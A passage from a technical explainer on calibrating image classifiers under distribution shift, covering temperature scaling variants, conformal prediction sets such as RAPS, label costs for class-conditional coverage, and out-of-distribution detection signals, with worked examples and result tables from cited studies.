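This gain did not worsen calibration on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where the ECE stayed at 0.020. But the method depends on confidence falling when accuracy does, and it is meant to fix a problem in which confidence falls too little. In the foggy example, average confidence drops only from 98% to 95%, so α is 0.97. Even if calibrating on the hard set gave 50% for every image, the blend would lower confidence in fog only from 84% to 83%, when it should be 60%. This also seems to happen on ImageNet-A, where an ECE of 0.381 remains. Zou and colleagues also found that their α was further from the best value on the most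 difficult collections.

### A temperature for each image

A single temperature per collection still treats an easy photograph and a hard one alike. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, choose one for each image from its free energy:

F = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

F measures the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For the elephant photograph, with its top logit set at 12, F is −12.2. Lowering every logit by 10 would raise F to −2.2. Training tends to push F down on images like the training ones, so a high value suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

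Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. Into the second group they put photographs of textures, such as fabrics or surfaces, which belong to none of the classes. The temperature for an image is then

T(image) = T_ordinary − θ_1 × (height of the "correct" curve at F) + θ_2 × (height of the "wrong" curve at F)

with θ_1 and θ_2 fitted on the same images. If the energy is typical of mistakes, the temperature rises. One weakness follows from the formula. Far from both curves, both heights are close to zero, so an image with a truly extraordinary energy gets the ordinary temperature.

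Density-aware calibration, a 2023 method from Tomani's group, measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours among known images, in several layers of the network, and uses these distances to adjust the temperature. In principle, this can detect unusual features that are not reflected in the logits.

### Weighting the familiar images

Importance weighting gives more weight to the familiar images that resemble the new ones, but developers first have to estimate the density ratio from unlabelled images. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, states that the approach requires the label probabilities for a given input to stay the same and every kind of new input to occur in the old data. If the fitting set contains no foggy photographs, there are none to give more weight to. If it contains only a few, the result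 depends on those few labels.

Dong and colleagues compared several corrections for covariate shift on collections of digits. TransCal uses importance weighting, while PseudoCal blends images to build an artificial stand-in for the new collection. Their own method trains the network on labelled familiar images and unlabelled new ones. An extra output layer estimates the true label probabilities, and training penalises the network if images with the same score have different average estimates in the two collections. The last column shows the ECE when calibration uses labels for the new images:

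| Network and new images | Untreated | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Dong and colleagues | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| DenseNet40, house numbers | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.384 | 0.009 |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |

Importance weighting barely helped, and it made calibration slightly worse for LeNet-5 on house numbers. Dong and colleagues' method did far better but still fell well short of calibration with new labels. The extra layer learned from labels for familiar images, so its estimates for house numbers can also be wrong.

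### 420 networks on eight tasks

Most of these methods became known through tests on artificially corrupted images or small collections. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared them on changes that occur naturally. Two of its eight tasks involve sorting photographs into broad categories, such as kinds of animal, when the test images show subtypes missing from training. Another uses wildlife cameras in new places, and a fourth moves from photographs to drawings and paintings. The other four use mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, with new scanners, patients or staining methods.

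For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a broad collection of data. They used five training losses for each, which produced 420 models.

They suspected that comparisons with Kim and Kwon's method had been unfair, because it was the only one that used texture images, so they gave the same images to the other corrections. For temperature scaling, they added texture photographs to the fitting set, each labeled with equal probability for every class, and then fitted T as usual. The best number of textures varied by task, but they used about 10% of the size of the ordinary fitting set throughout, which was a good compromise.

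For single networks, the corrections that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. When every method used the textures, they did not differ significantly, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as the energy-based method. The energy-based method's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the images used to fit it, not from the energy formula. Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and changed little on many of the other tasks.

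Roschewitz and colleagues found that, surprisingly, photographs of fabric can help calibrate a network for mammograms, and that textures helped whether or not they resembled the task's own images. This is probably because they raise the fitted temperature, and most networks are overconfident under shift. In the two-class example, suppose the fitting set contains clear photographs plus a tenth as many textures, on which the network's lead is 3. The fitted temperature rises from 1.8 to 2.0. Confidence in fog falls from 84% to 81%, closer to the true accuracy of 60%, but confidence on clear photographs falls from 90% to 88%, which is now too low.

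The real networks showed the same trade-off. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images. By the same reasoning, using textures should worsen calibration if a network is already underconfident on the new images.

Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling didn't help on cloudy satellite images, but they fitted it only on clean images, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from fitting it on texture images.

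#### Changing the training instead

Two of the training losses, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, are designed to prevent overconfidence from the start. With 17 classes and the 5% label smoothing that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the target is 95.3% for the correct class and 0.3% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit is 5.8 higher than each of the others, whereas the ordinary log loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Entropy regularisation adds a term that lowers the loss when the scores are more spread out.

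Neither was reliable alone, but without later correction, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with missing subtypes, their ECE was half that of networks trained the ordinary way. Under shift, they weren't significantly different from networks corrected with textures. This is useful for a developer who can't recalibrate later. After recalibration, though, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary one.

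Starting from a foundation model helped more consistently. Whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues used, these models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and textures improved their calibration further. The advantage came from the earlier training rather than size. A vision transformer that started from a foundation model was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, and among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse. Foundation models can still be poorly calibrated, though, as the satellite encoders that were so overconfident under clouds show.

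#### Ensembles need less correction

Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the scores of random groups of three networks. These ensembles were better calibrated than the individual networks under every correction, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

However, the textures that helped single networks often hurt ensembles. The ensembles' calibration got worse on the shifted retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and worsened even more on familiar images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the members disagree, so also lowering each member's confidence probably reduces it too much.

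The order of the steps also mattered. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one temperature for the finished ensemble was usually better on familiar images. A plausible explanation is that averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, so the single temperature raises its confidence, including on unfamiliar images, where confidence should be lower.

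All these results are measured with ECE and the Brier score. They don't show whether the second or third percentage on a displayed list is right, or whether the five listed scores add up to the inclusion rate. The other recalibration studies don't show this either. Giving textures equal labels raises the lower percentages as it reduces the first. That may be an improvement for a blurred photograph of a known animal, but nobody has measured it.

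### Without labels, nobody can check the repair

Roschewitz and colleagues used labels for the shifted images to tell which corrections worked, but a developer whose app receives photographs from strangers usually doesn't have such labels.

The one-number model from the day and night example shows why this matters. Suppose it meets a new, unlabelled collection in which 40% of the pictures, instead of 10%, are night pictures. Under covariate shift, its guess of A is still right for 90% of the day pictures and 30% of the night ones, and so for

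0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

of the collection. Under label shift, the rates to hold fixed are different ones. Night pictures made up 3.6% of the A pictures in training and 43.8% of the B pictures. To reach 40% night pictures overall, only about 9% of the new collection can be A. The same unlabelled photographs are therefore consistent with an accuracy of 66% and of 9%, and they contain nothing that would settle which is true.

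Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Even someone who knows the training population perfectly, and knows exactly how often each image occurs in the new population, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for the new label probabilities.

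The theorem concerns accuracy, but it also limits recalibration. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so anyone who could confirm the calibration would also know the accuracy. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for prediction sets that must cover every class.

The problem can be solved with the right assumption. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) derives an estimate of the calibration error from unlabelled new images, provided only the class frequencies have changed. But the assumption needs support from outside the data. In the day and night example, a developer who wrongly assumed covariate shift would set the score for A to 66% and still be wrong by 57 points.

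Other methods rely on patterns that have held in past tests. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the accuracy on those images. They then estimate the accuracy on new images as the share of those images above the same threshold. Across many shifts, including ImageNet-C, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though their own theorem means the method must sometimes fail.

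Recalibration can use an estimate like this in place of the missing labels, by choosing the temperature that makes average confidence equal the estimated accuracy. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) develops a label-free correction for networks that classify the points of a graph, and notes that it is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate behind it. In the foggy example, where accuracy is 60%, an estimate of 80% would lead to a temperature of 2.2. Average confidence would then match the estimate, but the network would still be overconfident by 20 points.

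Li and colleagues try to get around this by using a second model. They argue that a network's own outputs become biased when images differ from its training data, so they combine its scores with CLIP's and estimate its accuracy from how well it agrees with the combination. Across 18 test collections, the estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the error was 7.3 points. The approach depends on the two models making different mistakes, which seems doubtful if blur has removed the evidence both need.

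A modest number of labels would often be enough to show that a recalibration has failed. If a network is right 60% of the time, checking 100 random new photographs estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 5 points, which would easily reveal the 24-point error in fog. But the check applies only to similar photographs, and the next user may have a different camera or live somewhere with snow.

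## Does a list of varying length hold up better than a fixed one?

A top-10 list always has ten names, but a prediction set can have one name for an easy image and sixty for a hard one. Conformal prediction, the usual way to build such sets, guarantees that at a 90% target they contain the true label for at least 90% of images on average, even if the classifier is poor and its scores are badly calibrated. The guarantee doesn't apply to unfamiliar images, because it requires new images to come from the same population as the labelled images used to set up the method.

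### A threshold from ten photographs

The common version, split conformal prediction, starts with n labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each one, the developer calculates a nonconformity score, which is high if the classifier did badly on the true label. The simplest choice is 1 minus the softmax score of that label. With ten invented images, sorted from best to worst:

| Held-out image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
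|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score of the true label | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Nonconformity score | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the n nonconformity scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The set for a new image contains every label whose nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold.

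For an 80% target, the position is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the threshold is 0.83 and the set includes every label with a softmax score of at least 17%. For the elephant photograph from the Keras example, with scores of 82.7%, 11.2% and 6.1%, that leaves only "Indian elephant". For a 90% target, the position is 10, the minimum score falls to 4%, and the set contains all three names. For a 95% target, the position is 11, but there is no eleventh image, so the set has to contain all 1,000 classes. A useful 95% set needs at least 19 held-out images.

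*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* explains the guarantee through ranks. Sorting the nonconformity score of the new image's true label with the ten held-out scores gives each image a rank from 1 to 11. If the eleven images are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. At the 80% target, the set contains the true label if the new image ranks among the lowest nine, and the chance of that is 9/11, or 82%. This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, but a worse classifier has higher nonconformity scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets longer.

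The 82% is an average over many repetitions, each with ten fresh held-out images. Any one set of ten could give a threshold that is too low, but this risk shrinks as the number of held-out images, n, grows.

A fixed-length list can have the same coverage guarantee as one of varying length. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, state the guarantee for any family of sets that grows as one tuning number increases. That number could be k, chosen so that the top k guesses contain the true label for enough of the held-out images. So on familiar images, the benefit of varying the length has to be shorter lists rather than better coverage.

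### How RAPS adapts the length

The simple rule has an odd consequence if the scores are very spread out. If no label reaches 17%, the set is empty, although the classifier is at its least certain. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead add up the scores from the top of the ranking. Their method, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), gives the label at rank r the total

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_r + λ × max(0, r − k_reg)

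where s_1 is the highest softmax score. The last term is a penalty λ for each rank beyond k_reg. The threshold again comes from the totals of the true labels on held-out images. Suppose it is 0.95, with λ = 0.02 and k_reg = 3. Leaving out a random step for borderline labels, two invented photographs give:

| Rank | Clear photograph: score | Total | Blurred photograph: score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
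| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 5 | | | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 6 | | | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 7 | | | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 8 | | | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The clear photograph gets a set of two names and the blurred one a set of seven.

RAPS includes the penalty because the order of labels far down the ranking is mostly noise. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target, sets averaged 10.4 labels without the penalty and 2.11 with RAPS. A fixed-length list, which switched between two neighbouring lengths to reach exactly 90%, averaged 2.63. On ImageNet-V2, RAPS averaged 5.69 labels and the fixed list 7.18. In both cases, varying the length reduced the average number of labels by about a fifth. Coverage on ImageNet-V2 stayed at 90%, but only because Angelopoulos and colleagues took the held-out images from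 ImageNet-V2 too.

The penalty shortens sets partly by covering hard images less often. With λ = 0.1, sets with at most one name contained the true label 92% of the time, while sets with seven to ten names contained it only 71% of the time. Without a penalty, coverage was 88% for the shortest sets and 97% for those with more than 100 names. Overall coverage was 90% in both cases. So even on familiar images, a heavy penalty can make long sets contain the true label much less often than the target.

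### What blur and frost do to the sets

Zhang and colleagues set a RAPS threshold on 25,000 clean ImageNet pictures, with a target of 95%, and then applied it to corrupted versions of 25,000 others. Corrupted and clean pictures aren't exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applied. Hard images are again those on which the classifier's log loss was above 0.72:

| Images | Coverage | Median set size, hard images | Sets with at most one name | Of these, wrong (estimate) |
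|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | 15 | 56% | 4% |
| Defocus blur | 0.91 | 59 | 20% | 7% |
| Snow | 0.86 | 41 | 23% | 12% |
| Frost | 0.76 | 46 | 16% | 26% |
| Zoom blur | 0.73 | 44 | 15% | 20% |
| Glass blur | 0.72 | 63 | 10% | 20% |

(The last two columns follow from counts in the paper. The estimate treats a one-name set as wrong if the image was hard, because a name normally needs a high score to stand alone. For clean images, this matches the coverage that Zhang and colleagues report for such sets.)

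Coverage was still 0.94 or 0.95 under milder corruptions such as fog, JPEG compression and changes in brightness. Under severe corruptions, the sets' coverage fell less than the fixed list's top-10 inclusion rate. Compared with clean images, glass blur lowered coverage by 24 points and the inclusion rate by 43, while frost lowered them by 20 and 28. But the sets for hard images were also several times as long as the list of ten, so some of the advantage comes from naming more classes.

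In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with people, the prediction sets contained the right label for 95% of the corrupted pictures, compared with about 80% on average across the five corruptions. Participants may therefore have benefited more from the sets than users could expect to under frost or glass blur.

The sets grew because the scores became more spread out. The threshold doesn't change for a frosted picture, so a set gets longer only if the classifier gives the leading names less of the total. If the classifier is confident in the wrong names, the set is short and leaves out the right one. For the cat with elephant skin, the threshold of 0.95 from the example above would give a set of only two names, Indian elephant and indri.

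The table shows that one-name sets became much rarer under corruption, as they should. But those that remained were wrong up to six times as often as on clean images, and a user who sees a single name has no visible reason to doubt it.

Underconfidence on clean images partly protected some recent networks' percentages, but it probably wouldn't help here, because it also lowers the totals on the held-out images and therefore the threshold. If an image belongs to none of the classes, its set is wrong however long it is.

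### Weighting the held-out images

If the developer knows how the mix of images has changed, the guarantee can be restored. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each held-out image by its density ratio w, as in importance weighting. For a new image x, held-out image i gets the weight

w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)]

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to the new image. The method treats that image's nonconformity score as infinite because the score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

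*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups whose frequencies change, much like the day and night photographs in the earlier example, where w is 0.22 for day and 8 for night. Suppose nine of the ten held-out images show day scenes and the tenth, which has the highest nonconformity score, shows a night scene. For a new day photograph, the night image has 78% of the weight and practically determines the threshold. For a new night photograph, the infinite score has 44% of the weight. The ten real images have only 56%, less than the 80% target, so the set has to contain every class.

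More held-out images solve this, but once weighted, they provide only as much information as a smaller unweighted sample. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the size of that smaller sample, called the effective sample size, with a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 held-out photographs with 100 night scenes, it gives about 155.

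"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighting on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, where the task was to predict a number rather than a class. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The estimated weights came from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p).

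Those inputs had only five numbers each, and Tibshirani and colleagues expect the ratio to be difficult to estimate for inputs with many dimensions. One of their own classifiers sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, which made that input's weight infinite, so they had to cap the classifier's probabilities. A network could easily tell frosted photographs from clean ones, so nearly every image would have this problem. Like importance weighting for recalibration, the method also can't make up for a held-out set with no frosted pictures, or for blur that changes the label probabilities.

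Large ratios weaken some guarantees even if they are rare. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. Some existing guarantees depend on the largest ratio, so they are only as strong as they would be with a held-out set 21 times smaller.

### How many new labels would it take?

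Weights are unnecessary if labelled images from the new population are available. The ImageNet-V2 result shows that this approach works for overall coverage with 5,000 held-out images, and Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 can be enough for useful sets. But sets with good overall coverage can still almost always miss certain classes.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, from July 2026, measured this for classifiers based on CLIP. All thresholds came from labels in the old population, with a target of 90%. The table compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class:

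| Shift | Overall coverage, shared → separate | Worst class, shared → separate | Average set size, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean to corrupted | 0.838 → 0.824 | 0.387 → 0.669 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 0.981 → 0.974 | 0.192 → 0.864 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 0.972 → 0.945 | 0.456 → 0.617 | 4.9 → 13.9 |

On two of the three shifts, overall coverage was above the target, probably because photographs are easier for CLIP than clip art or sketches. But on Office-Home, the sets for images of one class left out the correct label about four times out of five. Separate thresholds helped the worst class each time, but on DomainNet they nearly tripled the length of the sets and lowered average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 0.869 to 0.780.

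As with recalibration, unlabelled new images aren't enough to determine the thresholds if the shift is unrestricted. If it's unclear without labels whether some unusual pictures show huskies, a method has to allow for the possibility that they do, so it may add "husky" to sets unnecessarily.

With labels, each class needs at least

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α)

new images before it can have a finite threshold, where K is the number of classes and δ is the accepted chance that any class falls short of its target. For 60 classes, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, that is 74 images per class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same formula gives 101, or 101,000 labelled pictures in total, twice as many as in the whole ImageNet validation set. And this is only the minimum. In a test on recordings of human movement with 60 classes, 79 examples per class gave sets 4.4 times as long as ordinary per-class thresholds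 did. With 149 examples, they were still 2.25 times as long.

Placing every threshold within a tolerance ε requires a number of labels per class proportional to log(K)/ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate if the number of labels per class is fixed in advance. Developers need more labels if they can't choose which classes to collect. In a simulation with 345 classes, the minimum was 91 labels each. When the same total came from a random stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the classes still had no finite threshold.

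### Rare species

Per-class coverage is hard to achieve even without a shift if some classes are rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied a collection of photographs from the plant app Pl@ntNet with 1,081 species, many of which have only a handful of pictures. With a 90% target, a ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
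|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Scores adjusted for prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |
| One threshold per species | 780 | 0 |

The first method meets its target and gives short lists, but for almost 40% of species, the list omits the correct name at least half the time. The last method is unusable because, at a 90% target, any species with fewer than nine held-out photographs gets an infinite threshold and so appears in every list.

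The method in the middle row divides each softmax score by the species' share of the training images, then applies a single threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a score of 60% for a daisy species that makes up 2% of the training images and 3% for an orchid species that makes up 0.01%. The adjusted values are 30 and 300, so the orchid enters the set first. Correcting for label shift would give the same ranking if every species were equally common in the new images. Ding and colleagues prove that, with the true probabilities, no other rule achieves higher average coverage across species for the same average set size.

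Ding and colleagues also describe a compromise that averages the shared threshold with the per-species one. With 99% of the weight on the per-species threshold, sets averaged 7.6 names instead of 780. The study assumed that new photographs come from the same population as the training images. Under that assumption, both methods look like clear improvements for plant apps, where rare species often matter most to botanists, but the results don't show how either method performs on unfamiliar images.

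### What can someone do with a set of names?

A set doesn't show how likely each name is, which can matter even if its coverage is perfect. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes a doctor who assesses skin conditions from patients' photographs. If the set contains melanoma and psoriasis, the doctor can't tell whether the chance of melanoma is 50% or 2%, though the difference might decide whether the patient sees a specialist. The doctor could use the set to check a diagnosis already in mind, consider only the names in it, or treat them all as equally likely.

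The paper's other objection is that the 95% guarantee is an average over all patients and all possible held-out images, so it doesn't mean that a particular patient's set has a 95% chance of being right. Coverage can be well above 95% for some kinds of photograph and well below it for others. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without assumptions about the distribution, yet some applied papers describe conformal sets as giving "personalized" uncertainty.

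In 2025, Kiyani and colleagues offered a partial answer to the question of how to use a set. They proved that a cautious person, who wants the lowest loss that they can be 95% sure of not exceeding, should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this ignores what happens in the other 5% of cases, which may be disastrous. They instead minimise the highest average loss that is compatible with the coverage. For each action, this is

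worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside the set)

with the second term left out if it is negative.

One of their examples involves chest X-rays with four possible labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Doing nothing costs 0 if the patient is healthy and up to 100 otherwise. If the set contains only "normal", their losses give:

| Action | Worst loss inside | Worst loss outside | Result at α = 0.05 | Result at α = 0.28 |
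|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 28.0 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 70 | 11.1 | 25.4 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 70 | 11.1 | 25.4 |
| Further tests | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

At 95% coverage, the best choice is no action, but further tests become better once α is above 0.06. The last column uses the 72% coverage that Zhang and colleagues measured under glass blur. If coverage on unfamiliar scans fell that far and the doctor still assumed 95%, a doctor following the rule would do nothing when the patient should have more tests. People can use the rule to decide how to act on a set, but they need the value of α, which is unknown after a shift.

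In Wang and Dobriban's tests with these high losses, their method almost eliminated the most harmful decisions and had a lower average loss than Kiyani and colleagues' rule. With milder losses, the lowest average loss came from a third approach, which trusted the recalibrated scores and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. However, it made the most harmful decisions much more often. These results give some support to both sides, since percentages are better for keeping the average loss low if they are reliable, while sets protect better against rare disasters. But the new scans came from the same collection as the training scans, so neither approach was tested under a shift.

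### The missing comparison

The evidence so far doesn't separate the effects of varying the length and naming more classes. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared variable-length sets with fixed lists at equal coverage, but their held-out images came from the same population as the test images. Zhang and colleagues tested both on corrupted images, but the sets and lists had different lengths, and the lists' percentages weren't corrected for the corruption.

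A fairer test would compare prediction sets with recalibrated top-k lists of the same average length on the same shifted images. If the sets averaged 30 names under frost, the fixed list would also have 30. Any difference in coverage would then come from how the sets divide the names between easy and hard images. Showing people both kinds of list would test whether a changing length is a better warning than corrected percentages. It might not be, since a reader may learn as much from five low percentages as from 40 names, with much less effort.

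## Can a system tell when to withhold its list?

A prediction set of 40 names is close to no answer. A system could instead withhold the list, add a warning to it, or replace the names with a broader category such as "dog". To do any of these, it needs a number it can calculate from the image and a threshold for acting on that number.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong guesses

Two research fields supply such numbers. In OOD detection, researchers try to tell whether an image comes from outside the training population, and most of their tests use images of unknown classes. In selective prediction, they try to tell whether the classifier's guess is wrong, so that the system can withhold it. The two goals coincide only for some images:

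| Image | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal selective predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, first guess right | Shows the list | Shows the list |
| Familiar, first guess wrong | Shows the list | Withholds it |
| Shifted, first guess right | Depends on how much shift counts | Shows the list |
| Shifted, first guess wrong | Depends on how much shift counts | Withholds it |
| Unknown class | Withholds it | Withholds it |

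Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most OOD research aims to catch a classifier's mistakes but tests whether methods can detect outliers. They add that deciding how much blur makes a photograph an outlier is subjective, while anyone with the label can check whether the classifier's guess was wrong.

Neither goal quite fits a top-k list. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the first guess was right for 43% of frosted pictures, but the top ten included the right label for 70%. The benchmarks for selective prediction judge only the first guess, so an ideal selective predictor would withhold the 57% of lists whose first guess was wrong, even though nearly half of those included the right label.

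### Four signals

The simplest warning sign is a low maximum softmax score, which is the confidence already shown beside the first guess.

The second is free energy, which Kim and Kwon used for recalibration. It reflects the overall level of the logits, and a high value is a warning.

The third is distance in feature space. One version finds the training images whose features are closest to the new image's. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the features z are from the average μ_c of each class and takes the smallest result:

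distance = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary within a class. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the class average on the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, but one 2 units away on the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because that feature hardly varies in training. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first rescales every feature vector to the same length. It was the best method for 30 of the 44 ImageNet models in its tests.

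The fourth signal is disagreement within an ensemble. It equals the entropy of the average scores minus the average entropy of each member's scores, where entropy measures how spread out the scores are. With two networks and two classes:

| Scores for "wolf" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

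The average is 50% in both rows. In the first, both networks' scores indicate that the picture is ambiguous. In the second, the networks confidently predict different labels, which is more likely if the training data didn't determine how to classify the picture.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that disagreement can't be the right measure of unfamiliarity, because it shrinks as the training set grows even though unfamiliar images still exist. In their experiment with a related method, detection got worse as they added training data. Jaeger and colleagues calculated disagreement using dropout instead of separate networks, and found no clear advantage on shifted images or images from unknown classes.

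### Far and near unknown classes

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unknown-class images that also pass. These are the detector's misses. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, combined EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, with 21 detectors. The table gives the result of the best detector for each collection:

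| Unknown-class images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| SSB-Hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite, classifies the first two collections as far from ImageNet's classes and NINCO and SSB-Hard as near. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that for ImageNet this split reflects how hard the images are to detect, so the near collections are harder partly by definition. Some of the older collections contain objects from ImageNet's classes, which inflates their miss rates. NINCO's makers inspected every image to avoid this.

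Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". People had already mistaken these objects for known classes, so the pictures are probably harder than most photographs an app receives. But a wrong list would also look most convincing for these pictures. Larger models helped little. The best detector for a network with 6.7 billion parameters still missed 64.4% of the pictures, compared with 80.2% for ResNet-50.

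A developer would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because Rozumnyi and colleagues could choose the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. The best detector also depends on the network. In *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), a nearest-neighbour detector missed 44% of unknown-class images with ResNet-101 but 76% with a smaller EVA-02. The softmax score missed about 64% with both networks.

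The training recipe also affects how well detectors identify unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to that of the original recipe, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Mixup and CutMix, which reduce overconfidence, made the features and logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

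Softmax-type scores also give false alarms on images with more than one correct answer. A picture of a strawberry and an apple may rightly get a low top score, but a low top score is also treated as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures that fit several classes with pictures of unknown classes, such scores correctly ranked a random pair, one picture of each kind, only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

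### Which signals catch wrong guesses?

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three detectors separate right guesses from wrong ones on familiar images. One of them, GRAM, compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of training images. The table shows how often each ranked a random pair of images correctly:

| Detector | Right vs wrong guesses, familiar images | Unknown class vs familiar, guess right | Unknown class vs familiar, guess wrong |
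|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but doesn't help detect wrong guesses on familiar ones. The softmax score catches many wrong guesses, but it doesn't reliably separate unknown objects from known ones that the network has misclassified. This is a weakness in OOD detection, but it matters less to a user, because the top name on the list is wrong in both cases.

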